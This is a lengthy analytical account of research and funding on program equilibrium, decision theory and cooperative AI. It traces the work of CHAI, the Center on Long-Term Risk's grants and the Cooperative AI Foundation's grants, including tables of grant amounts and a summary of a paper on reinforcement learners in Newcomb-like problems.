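A lenient program whose proof search is limited to 10 characters cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the limit is too short to prove that the other program will defect. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. Two lenient programs cooperate with each other only while their searches are too short to find such a proof.

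Critch and colleagues conclude that greater openness between two institutions may set off a conflict that both want to avoid. This could happen if they cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well, and each is ready to defect as soon as it can confidently predict that the other will. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions adopt something closer to the strict rule before they reveal their inner workings.

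They also draft a "cooperative affidavit", which representatives of two institutions sign after inspecting each other's policies, culture and staff. It states that the institutions will cooperate. Each institution has already adopted a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, so the statement comes true even though it is not a contract and nobody enforces it.

The step from programs to institutions is the weakest part of the paper. A program does what its code specifies, but employees can ignore a policy, and inspectors can misjudge a culture. The paper extends the result to programs that behave partly at random. If each program cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other's probability of cooperating is at least *q*, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, if their searches are long enough. With *q* at 90%, that is at least 80%. But each program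 still has the other's complete code, and no inspection of an organization can provide an equivalent. The affidavit also relies on a simpler, self-referring proof of Löb's theorem that the three conjectured but had not found.

Even the formal theory had large gaps. Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when a strict program meets a lenient one, although each takes only a few lines to write. They guessed that the strict program would defect and the lenient one cooperate. They listed ten open problems in all and argued that game theorists should study such single encounters before asking which programs people would choose to submit.

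Of MIRI's work, the paper cites Critch's theorem and both "Robust Cooperation" papers, but nothing on Newcomb's problem or functional decision theory. Critch's 2016 paper had discussed Newcomb's problem and cited MIRI's case for a new decision theory. By 2022 he was presenting the same mathematics as a contribution to game theory, which readers could accept without taking a position on CDT.

### A small part of the center's work

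CHAI's publication list, *Research*, has roughly 800 entries from 2016 to 2023. Only four, about 0.5%, are directly about Newcomb-like problems or cooperation between agents that are similar or can read each other's code. They are Critch's journal article, the paper on institutions, Treutlein's paper on evidential cooperation, and *Similarity-based Cooperation*, which Treutlein wrote with Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and others. Including closely related work, such as Halpern's papers on ratifiable acts and translucent players, brings the total to about a dozen, or 1.5%.

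These shares are rough, because the list includes interviews, duplicates and papers by affiliates at other universities. But even if half the entries were not the center's own research, the four papers would make up only 1% of the rest. They also depended heavily on other institutions. Critch had proved his theorem at MIRI, and Oesterheld, the first author of *Similarity-based Cooperation*, was at Carnegie Mellon. Of the four, the paper on institutions has the best claim to be CHAI's own, and CHAI's list gives no journal or conference for it.

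A well-known host can still matter for such a small body of work. Dennis and Treutlein could study these questions as part of an ordinary doctorate while also writing about other things, so their careers did not depend on whether anyone cared about program equilibrium. Critch gained a co-author in Russell, whose textbook many AI researchers had read as students. CHAI also deliberately tried to reach the mainstream, and CHAI (2022) describes engaging with the wider AI research community as a requirement of its mission. We don't know how many readers the papers gained from Russell's name, and they may have had little influence despite their good host.

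By 2023 CHAI was shifting its attention toward language models and regulation. Russell reported that gifts from independent donors supported the center, which had added three postdocs, four affiliated professors and two graduate students in a year. In October 2022 it held its first government-funded workshop, where 51 people discussed how to build provably safe AI systems. Russell spent much of spring 2023 meeting legislators and officials in several countries.

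CHAI's website still carried that progress report in August 2026. The newer research that CHAI features includes a benchmark for AI systems that must learn when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. This work is much closer to the center's original aims than to MIRI's. Dennis has left, and the five-year renewal from 2021 ends in 2026.

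## Scholarships and research grants from the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity, paid for Johannes Treutlein's master's program at the University of Toronto before he came to CHAI. It also freed Arif Ahmed and Daniel Kokotajlo from teaching. Six of the grants its fund made for work in computing and game theory between 2020 and 2023 totaled about $675,000, most of which went to universities or their students.

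### Why a charity concerned with suffering studied decision theory

The Center on Long-Term Risk's main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering. According to its *About us* page, this includes the suffering of animals and possibly of artificial minds. Its researchers worry most about "s-risks", futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. They think advanced AI could lead to such futures through conflict, since powerful systems with different goals may fight or threaten one another.

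*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out CLR's research agenda on this problem. It starts from a puzzle in the study of war. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each. Both agree that country A would win a war 60% of the time, and a war would cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A on average and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. If they instead let a simulator they both trust pick the winner with the same odds, A gets 60 on average and B gets 40, so both do better by not fighting.

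Rational countries may fight anyway, because the loser of the simulation might refuse to hand over the territory. They may also disagree about the odds, since each side knows more about its own strength than the other does and has reason to hide or exaggerate it. AI systems might handle both problems better than people do if they can inspect one another's code and make binding commitments. The agenda therefore calls for more work on program equilibrium.

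But an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other no good choice but to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first, and they crash if they do it at the same time. Clifton feared that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might similarly rush to commit themselves to threats. Carrying out a threat is wasteful for everyone, and it could harm whatever the other side cares about most.

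The last part of the agenda deals with agents that have no contact with each other. It uses an example that Caspar Oesterheld adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason well about strange problems each receive the same letter. Each can reply C, which gives every other participant $2, or D, which gives the person replying $5. If everyone replies C, each gets $38 (19 × $2), compared with $5 if everyone replies D.

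A follower of CDT replies D, because one person's letter can't affect what the others write. A follower of EDT replies C if doing so is evidence that raises the probability of each of the others replying C by more than about 13 percentage points, since 13% of $38 is roughly the $5 given up.

An infinite universe might contain countless agents in this position, too far apart to communicate. The agenda suggests that, with so much at stake, giving AI systems the right decision theory may matter more than giving them the right goals. This very strong claim depends on several disputed premises. The universe has to be large enough, CDT has to be wrong, and someone has to explain what makes two agents similar enough for one's choice to be evidence about the other's. The agenda treats this last problem as unsolved. It also concedes that formal theory may be of limited use for understanding the AI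 systems that people build.

In its 2023 appeal for donations, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still argued that if distant agents give us reason to act on a compromise among many sets of values, it becomes much more important that even well-aligned AI systems cooperate with agents whose values differ from theirs. Oesterheld (2019) gave a more practical reason to study these problems. Software can easily be put in a prisoner's dilemma against a replica of itself, and successful programs normally exist in many copies.

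### The staff, the fellowship and the fund

CLR took its present name in 2020, when it combined the s-risk work of two older organizations, the Foundational Research Institute and the Effective Altruism Foundation. Its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* reports about 10 full-time staff. A year later CLR had about 14, and Clifton, Emery Cooper and Kokotajlo led its research.

The publications of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are an incomplete record of what its staff and grantees did. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* counts twelve research reports for 2021, but CLR kept much of its work private because it thought that drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. CLR also admitted that it had no systematic way to get outside experts to evaluate its research, so conference papers by its staff and grantees are among the few pieces of its work that independent referees have judged.

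The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has run a summer fellowship every year since 2020. Fellows usually spend two months at the London office under a researcher's supervision. They usually earn £4,925 a month, according to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship*. Some are undergraduates, while others are far into a doctorate and bring their own project. In 2021 there were 14 summer fellows in two cohorts. One of them, Lewis Hammond, returned to his doctorate in computer science and began working part-time for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Another, Nicolas Macé, joined CLR.

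A few fellows produced academic work. Julian Stastny's project became a paper on agents that are willing to cooperate but disagree about what a fair bargain would be, and two workshops at the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it. But CLR mainly wanted the fellowship to develop careers, and most of the researchers it hired over a four-year period had been fellows.

The CLR Fund supports people outside the organization. A simple majority of its managers decides each grant, and universities may take no more than 10% on top of direct costs for overheads. The fund has made 46 grants since 2018, many of them on quite different subjects, such as the suffering of wild animals. Others supported work in computing and game theory, including $85,144 for Timothy Chan to take a master's degree in computer science and more than $78,000 for Samuel Martin's research on safety when several AI systems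 interact. The table shows six more grants in these fields:

| Recipient | First payment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, for Michael Wellman's work | October 2021 | $251,060 | Two years of research on bargaining agents |
| Johannes Treutlein | June 2020 | $144,579 | Master's degree in computer science at Toronto |
| Caspar Oesterheld | August 2021 | $100,000 | Doctoral studies in computer science |
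| Anthony DiGiovanni | August 2020 | $83,343 | Three semesters of a doctorate in statistics at Michigan |
| Nisan Stiennon | May 2021 | $81,000 | One year of research on what it means to cooperate |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | September 2023 | $15,277 | Teaching buy-out for research on safe Pareto improvements |
| Total for these six | | $675,259 | |

### Students and independent researchers

Treutlein first asked for 129,784 Canadian dollars to cover two years. A little over 40% was for tuition, and the rest was for living expenses and anything that would free up time for work. The fund added money when the pandemic delayed the start of his course, and again when he extended his studies. It described the grant as an investment in his career, citing his grades, his admission to several competitive programs and his decision to leave a successful career in music.

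The managers also cited a paper on decision theory that Treutlein had written with Oesterheld, Carl Shulman, Aron Vallinder and William MacAskill, the critic of functional decision theory. The paper argues that someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is right has a reason to lean toward EDT, even if they think it is probably wrong. In a large universe, their choice could be evidence about what a vast number of similar agents do, which means far more is at stake if EDT is right.

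The managers hoped Treutlein would contribute occasionally to work on s-risks, but did not expect him to make it his main subject. He published his paper on cooperation between distant agents in 2023, after moving to Berkeley. But he had worked out a bargaining model of such cooperation by 2019, before the grant, so the scholarship can't have led to the idea.

DiGiovanni's grant replaced a teaching job. The first $36,081 covered a semester's tuition and a stipend of $2,700 a month. He estimated that this freed 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, so the fund paid about $160 per extra hour of research. That is expensive for the hours alone, but the managers, who had already accepted him for the summer fellowship, also thought that teaching an introductory class would be much worse for his career, and his supervisor agreed.

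DiGiovanni then published with that supervisor on learning in repeated games, and later joined CLR's research staff. In a 2023 conference paper, he and Clifton extended program equilibrium to players with private information. Each player's program can disclose that player's information on the condition that the other's does the same, which addresses one of the two causes of war in Clifton's agenda. The funding led to academic work on CLR's questions, but it also helped move a doctoral student out of a university, much as MIRI's workshops had done.

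The fund gave Oesterheld $50,000 and then another $50,000. He was in the fourth year of a doctorate at Duke University and expected to move to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon that focused on his interests. The fund's managers wanted him to have more time for research and to visit collaborators more often. He already had a solid publication record, so the funding supported a line of work he had already begun.

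Stiennon had no university post and would otherwise have worked in industry. He proposed to prove theorems about what it means for an agent to be trying to cooperate, partly by using the reflective oracles MIRI researchers had invented. CLR wanted agents that reliably cooperate with any other agent that is also trying to cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell later described lenient programs that seem to be trying to cooperate yet defect against each other, which shows why "trying to cooperate" is hard to define.

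The managers relied on Stiennon's CV, a reference and a conversation with one of CLR's staff, and they were not sure his methods were the right ones. His later talk at CHAI on "metagames" and the 2022 paper on program equilibria for which Oesterheld thanked him were on related subjects.

Sauerberg planned to study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how delegated agents play a game that leave every principal at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. For example, two owners of AI systems might instruct them to replace any fight with a harmless contest, won by whichever system would have won the fight. Sauerberg wanted to use cryptographic commitments, which let a player fix a choice in advance without revealing it and later prove what it was.

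The fund has published only one-line descriptions for new recipients since 2022, so its reasons for choosing Sauerberg are not on record. His 2025 paper with Oesterheld, on safe Pareto improvements that use promises other players can check afterwards, closely fits the purpose of the grant.

### Michael Wellman's grant

Unlike the students, Wellman held a named chair at Michigan, headed the computer science division and led its Strategic Reasoning Group. His grant, the largest of the six, paid for part of his and a senior scientist's time, a graduate student, travel and computing.

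Wellman's specialty is empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for games that are too complicated to write down as a table of payoffs. The researcher picks a few strategies, simulates them against one another many times, and enters the average results in a table. The table defines a smaller game, and a computer can find its equilibrium. A learning program then searches for a new strategy that does well against that equilibrium, the researcher adds it to the table, and the process repeats. Wellman proposed to improve the method and apply it to AI agents that bargain.

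The managers hoped that his publications would interest other machine learning researchers in bargaining, and that his group would produce training environments and algorithms that others could use. They disagreed about whether this research would eventually be worth much, but decided it was a good bet. In 2023 Wellman and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, published work on agents that negotiate over how to divide a set of items, and tested the agents against people. The topic matches the grant, but this doesn't establish that the grant paid for any of the work.

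The Center on Long-Term Risk cited three connections as evidence that Wellman took the risks of advanced AI seriously: he was affiliated with CHAI, had received money from the Future of Life Institute, and had presented at a MIRI workshop. Counting the Center itself, four organizations in this small field had supported or hosted him.

Counting Wellman, a senior computer scientist, separately for each of the four organizations would overstate how widely these ideas spread. His connections to them also don't show that he held any particular view on Newcomb's problem. His talk for MIRI and his project for the Future of Life Institute were both about AI in financial markets, and he could study bargaining, a standard topic in game theory, without giving up CDT. CLR's grant paid for established expertise on conflict between AI systems, which was only one of the two concerns in its agenda.

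### Conflicts of interest

The fund doesn't make grants to CLR or its affiliated projects, but it does support former staff. Treutlein, Tobias Pulver and Kaj Sotala had all worked at CLR, and together they received about $260,000. Pulver received $65,397 for a master's degree in international studies, and Sotala received $50,083 to study the mind as a collection of interacting agents.

The managers disclosed these relationships. For both Treutlein and Pulver, they wrote that two of the three managers had worked with the applicant, that the third was also in favor, and that they had carefully considered the potential conflict of interest. For Sotala, they argued instead that his research differed from CLR's priorities and so suited a grant better than a job.

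Disclosure is a weak safeguard here, though it lets donors judge for themselves. The fund decides by majority, so two of its three managers can approve a grant without the third, and the third manager's agreement added little protection. The managers also had a reason to favor people they knew. They said that grants within their network were particularly cost-effective for them, presumably because they already knew so much about the applicants. They also said they were putting time into getting to know people outside it.

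Applicants the fund's managers didn't know could get a tougher review. In 2019, four people asked the fund for $75,000 to model races to build AI. The managers granted $20,000 after consulting advisers inside and outside CLR, one of whom examined the project in detail and reached a tentatively negative view.

The fund's explanation of Oesterheld's grant does not discuss a conflict of interest. He and Treutlein had drafted an early version of the agenda's part on agents with limited computing power, and Treutlein and Kokotajlo had done the same for the part on acausal reasoning. The managers viewed Treutlein's plans favorably because they followed the agenda. The fund therefore judged some people's work by CLR priorities that they had helped to set.

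CLR's choices of recipients look reasonable. Toronto and Berkeley admitted Treutlein, and Duke had admitted Oesterheld years before his grant, so people with no stake in CLR also thought well of them. But those admissions don't show whether an unknown applicant would have used the money better.

### What a trial-and-error learner does in Newcomb's problem

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and a fourth author from this network turned an old philosophical question into one about machine learning: what happens when a system that learns from rewards faces a predictor? NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for a spotlight presentation.

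In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior. The paper is about value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings. They usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try another to check their estimates. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends on the situation and the action taken, but not on the learner's policy, which is how likely it is to choose each action.

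This assumption can fail for self-driving cars. Suppose an experiment makes a car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving may look better, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time to each journey. But if all such cars are always careful, people learn that they can cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested. The reward for careful driving depends on whether the car has a policy of careful driving.

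Bell and colleagues model Newcomb's problem in the same way. Their predictor knows how likely the agent is to take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box always adds 5. The average rewards are then as follows:

| How often the agent takes one box | Reward when it takes one | Reward when it takes both | Reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
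| Always | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But in every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is at least as good as the alternatives, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 15 on any occasion when it took both. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 0 instead of 5 if it took only one. It is the only ratifiable policy in this problem, and it earns half as much as the best policy.

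The paper's main theorem is that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. The theorem applies to learners that in the long run almost always take an action with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles.

A learner that has almost settled on taking one box shows why the theorem holds. The predictor nearly always fills the opaque box, so the learner's estimate for taking one box is close to 10. Every so often it experiments by taking both and gets about 15. Its estimate for taking both rises above its estimate for taking one, and it switches. The predictor then starts leaving the opaque box empty. The estimate for taking one box falls to 0, but the estimate for taking both falls only to 5, so the learner keeps taking both and ends up with 5.

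It can avoid this only by not experimenting enough. A learner that never tries taking both boxes has no accurate estimate of the payoff from doing so, so it can go on taking one box forever. Bell and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for such learners. It requires only that the actions they take are equally good, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action.

The result also applies when an agent plays a symmetric game against a copy that follows the same policy. That policy is ratifiable if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a value-based learner that keeps experimenting and settles on a policy will therefore defect against its own copy. With the payoffs used earlier, each copy gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. This kind of failure worried CLR, and it can arise even if no one programs the agent to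 follow CDT.

The result that reinforcement learning leads to CDT depends on a predictor that knows the agent's probabilities but not which action it will take. In the more usual version, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy. A learner then finds that taking one box has paid more, so standard methods teach it to take one. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program's choices can be practically random even though anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, takes a different approach and produces agents that generally side with EDT.

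### Learners that never settle

Some learners can't settle on any policy. In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, you get 10 if you and Death are in different cities and 0 otherwise, and Death knows your probabilities. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average, and it is also the only ratifiable one. But epsilon-greedy learners, a common kind, always put nearly all their probability on the action that currently looks best. This means they can't toss a fair coin, so by the theorem they never settle on a policy.

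Such a learner stays in Damascus until Damascus looks bad, then flees to Aleppo until Aleppo looks bad, and so on. It earns close to 0 because its choice at any given moment is almost certain, so Death is nearly always waiting. This happens even though it may spend half its time in each city and so appear to follow the best policy.

Another common type, the softmax learner, can do better. It gives every action some probability, favors those that look better, and becomes less random over time. The paper tests it on a variant in which you get 5 even if Death finds you in Aleppo. Ideally, you then go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In tens of thousands of simulated runs, the learner reliably learned to do this if its randomness faded slowly enough.

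Even softmax learners fail in some problems. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner almost certainly never settles. They suspect the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10, a win scores 1, and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, but they could support this only with simulations.

These problems are far simpler than anything a real AI system faces. The paper leaves open what happens with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and which companies now widely use to train language models. It is useful in practice as a warning that a system can learn accurately from experience and still end up with a bad policy if others respond to what it is disposed to do.

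*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on the result, citing it as a reason to evaluate whole policies, and implements a simple agent based on Vanessa Kosoy's theory for Newcomb-like problems. The project grew out of a mentoring program for AI safety, so it shows that the result was useful within the network but is little evidence of how it was received elsewhere.

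### How the four authors came together

James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse formed a team to work on Newcomb-like problems for the first AI Safety Camp, a ten-day research retreat on Gran Canaria in April 2018. They called the team "Safe AF". Linsefors had the idea for the camp while looking for people to do AI safety research with. According to Linsefors and a fellow organizer, the camp accepted 25 of 32 applicants, and 21 could come. Participants named the topics that interested them, formed five teams around the most popular ones, and prepared online for about six weeks. Some members of Safe AF may already have known one another, but they began collaborating through the camp.

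The camp cost only €11,572. MIRI gave €3,223 and the Centre for Effective Altruism gave €2,961. The rest came from Greg Colbourn and Linsefors's relatives Lotta and Claes. The paper acknowledges the camp's funders and organizers as well as the Foundational Research Institute, CLR's predecessor, but doesn't specify what the institute contributed. The US National Science Foundation also supported Oesterheld.

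CLR's scholarship for Oesterheld came more than three years after the camp, so it played no part in starting this work. The connection with MIRI continued in the meantime. Pace (2019) lists posts by Linsefors and Skalse from MIRI's Summer Fellows Program in July 2018, including one by Skalse about agents with the same source code but different goals.

The organizers had deliberately limited the camp to people who already cared about AI safety, and did not try to win over outside researchers. But by the time the paper appeared, Bell was at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Oesterheld at Duke and Skalse at Oxford. The question reached a major machine learning conference because people who already took it seriously had moved into academic research. The retreat where they began the paper had cost less than one semester of DiGiovanni's scholarship.

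## The Cooperative AI Foundation and its funder

CLR's grants for computing and game theory were small by university standards. In May 2021 a Swiss nonprofit committed $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), for research on cooperation among AI systems and people. That was about 22 times the total of the six CLR grants in the earlier table. CAIF gave most of its grants to university computer scientists. From the start it supported some decision theory, at a lab that received far more money directly from the Swiss nonprofit.

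### How the foundation began

The foundation grew out of two papers by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and colleagues. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020) laid out a research program for AI systems that can find ways to benefit together, and grouped the abilities they would need under four headings: understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions. A shorter commentary, "Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground", appeared in *Nature* on May 4, 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation regards the two papers as the start of the field, according to its *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*.

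Program equilibrium fits under commitment, since a player who submits a readable program is committed to whatever the program does. But researchers can pursue most of the agenda without taking a view on Newcomb's problem.

The Cooperative AI Foundation noted on its first website that the *Nature* commentary had also announced the foundation and its $15 million. An archived page from the foundation lists five prospective trustees. Three of them, Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, had worked on the commentary. The other two were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of the Swiss nonprofit.

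CAIF looks for research that is important, tractable and unlikely to happen without its support. It also tries to avoid work that would help AI systems harm people as much as it helps them cooperate. Clifton had raised this danger about credible commitments.

### A funder with an interest in decision theory

The Swiss nonprofit began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later Macroscopic Ventures. OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures* reproduces the nonprofit's legal purpose from the Swiss commercial register. That purpose is to improve the quality of life of future generations, especially by supporting research on how to avoid technological risks. The statement lists decision and game theory, AI, moral philosophy, population ethics and several other subjects as particularly relevant.

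Two recent descriptions of the funder mention cooperative AI but not decision theory. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry last edited in December 2023, includes decision theory among the fields in which the nonprofit makes grants. The April 2026 version, EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, instead lists conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. Forum users write these entries, so they are weak evidence of the funder's priorities, but the nonprofit's own profile, Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, also leaves out decision theory.

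Some of the money came from cryptocurrency. Donnelly was an early employee of Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and became chief of staff at Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, in 2019. According to an account published by ABI, a bankruptcy association, FTX let early employees buy its digital tokens for five cents each. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary as tokens, about 11.2 million in all, and FTX sent them to the Swiss nonprofit as a grant at his request. Weeks later, public trading opened at $1 per token, which made the grant worth about $11.2 million on paper.

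By July 2022 the nonprofit had around $200 million in assets. It had also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million from all investors, according to the EA Forum. Those investments may explain part of its later growth. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, and its 2026 profile describes a team of 14 that puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments.

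The nonprofit has also funded CLR, and the organizations share people. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists Jesse Clifton, who wrote CLR's research agenda, as a trustee and gives his job as grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, was a CLR summer fellow in 2021. These connections made it easy for CLR's ideas to reach CAIF, though they don't show who influenced any particular grant.

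### The first twelve grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gave its first major grant, $500,000, to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Vincent Conitzer was setting up at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CAIF's *Announcements* page, the Center for Emerging Risk Research would provide another $3 million. On the same page, CAIF announced $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join a new machine learning lab at Oxford. The FOCAL grant was then 71% of the money CAIF had announced.

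CAIF then funded many other projects. By December 19, 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had published these 12 grants:

| Lead researchers and host | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Decision and game theory for advanced agents |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | Machine learning with several agents |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | A contest for cooperative AI agents |
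| Akbir Khan, University College London | £10,000 | Influencing how opponents learn |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | Defining and signaling intentions |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | Cooperation that arises without being designed |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | Leaders that commit to a strategy |
| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | Combining the preferences of many people |
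| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation by language models |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | Measuring how well AI agents cooperate |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | How cooperative norms emerge |

The nine grants made in dollars total $2,722,119, of which FOCAL received 18.4%. The other three total £176,370 and €172,000. Of the 12 grant summaries, only FOCAL's mentions decision theory.

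This is a crude way to measure CAIF's support for the subject. FOCAL also works on game theory, so only part of its $500,000 went to decision theory, and less still to Newcomb-like problems. But some other projects come close to decision theory without using the term. Halpern's comes closest, because two agents can share an intention only if each has suitable beliefs about what the other intends and will do. Adding his grant to FOCAL's would raise the share to 22.9%.

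Counting only CAIF's money also misses most of what its funder spent on FOCAL. The funder gave FOCAL $3 million directly, more than all nine of CAIF's dollar grants combined. Anyone who looked only at CAIF would therefore underestimate its funder's interest in the foundations of decision and game theory.

Several recipients, including Conitzer, Jaques and Foerster, are on CAIF's list of advisers. Conitzer's and Jaques's projects received $950,000, or 35% of the dollar total. The list dates from after these grants, so they may have become advisers later. In a young field, the best applicants may well also be the best advisers, but CAIF then needs independent reviewers for their proposals, much as the CLR Fund did when former colleagues applied.

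### Cooperation without a new decision theory

Most of the projects study ways to achieve cooperation that CDT already allows. Khan's grant was for "opponent shaping", in which an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the other agents learn. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is a simple illustration. Suppose you play it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, against an opponent who learns from experience. An opponent who always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while one who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, so an opponent who cares about the long run can learn that cooperating is better for them.

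A player's moves affect the opponent's later moves, so a follower of CDT has a good reason to play this way. Neither player has to read the other's code or treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. But the method can't help two programs that meet only once, because it depends on repeated play.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other players respond to it. A driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel is such a leader, but that commitment benefits only the driver. The Harvard project looked for commitments that encourage the others to cooperate. The leader could be one of the agents or the person who designs the rules.

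Hadfield-Menell's contest, held as part of the 2023 NeurIPS conference, tested how well AI agents cooperate. Researchers submitted agents, and the organizers placed them with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations that called for skills such as bargaining, coordination and enforcing agreements. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes. It used Melting Pot, an existing set of test games for learning agents, so it reached machine learning researchers through a format they already knew. To follow a paper on program equilibrium, they would first have to learn the theory.

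The later grants reflect the arrival of capable language models. Jaques and Levine planned to measure how well these models negotiate, deceive, reason about morals and understand others in conversations with people. Kleiman-Weiner had language models and other learning agents share an exhaustible resource, and studied which norms emerge and how communication helps sustain them. Chakraborty and Wellman wanted to score agents by the outcomes they achieve, so that an agent gets credit for finding a clever way to cooperate as well as for caring about others.

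Barfuss's project is closer to a question from the previous section. Like Bell and colleagues, he wanted to know how learning affects cooperation, but he approached the question through the study of complex systems. He studied large public goods games, in which everyone benefits from contributions but each player would rather let others contribute, and asked when learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to. His grant summary doesn't mention predictors or copies.

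Two other grants dealt with standard problems in neighboring fields. Procaccia looked for ways to choose an AI system's policy on behalf of a group. One of his methods multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Suppose plan A gives two people 9 and 1, and plan B gives each of them 4. Adding favors A, by 10 to 8, but multiplying favors B, by 16 to 9. If we measure the second person's benefits in units half as large, the sums become 11 and 12, so adding now favors B. Both products double, so multiplying still favors B. The method therefore doesn't require anyone to decide how one person's units compare with another's.

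Gerstenberg and Sadigh studied how people decide whether one agent helped or hindered another. Their models simulate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. These simulations rely only on ordinary cause and effect, so the project avoids the gap in functional decision theory that Schwarz criticized.

### Testing an early prediction

In CAIF's early days, someone who worked at both CAIF and CLR objected online to a description of CAIF's work as foundational game theory. The commenter expected most of CAIF's grants and staff time to go to machine learning, with some support for the natural and social sciences. The commenter also said that CAIF did not focus on s-risks and had no formal affiliation with CLR, although some people worked at both. CAIF's founders and leaders had a variety of catastrophic risks in mind.

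The grants narrowly support the prediction. Five of the nine dollar grants were clearly for machine learning: the contest and the projects on leaders, negotiation, measurement and norms. They total $1,365,173, or 50.2%. Including Procaccia's project, which uses a machine learning technique to infer people's preferences, raises the share to 58.7%. Both grants in pounds were for machine learning, and Barfuss's grant in euros was for a study of learning agents. The part of the prediction about staff time is harder to check.

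CAIF moved further in this direction over the next few months. By July 22, 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation had published five more grants, none of which mentions decision theory:

| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | Agents that adapt quickly to new teams |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How AI systems acquire goals such as spite |
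| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | 639,830 Swedish kronor | Measuring the ability to coerce |
| Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | Help for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 Swedish kronor | Risks to peace from interacting AI agents |

The total rose to $3,086,800, so FOCAL's share fell to 16.2%. The share that clearly went to machine learning rose to 56%, because Vinitsky and Doshi-Velez both use learning agents. Decision theory's share of the published grant money fell from 71%, when CAIF announced its first two grants, to about a sixth in mid-2025. CAIF continued to support FOCAL, whose grant ran until 2025, but published no second grant that mentioned decision theory. Four more grants that CAIF made in 2025 were not yet on the list and could change the figure slightly.

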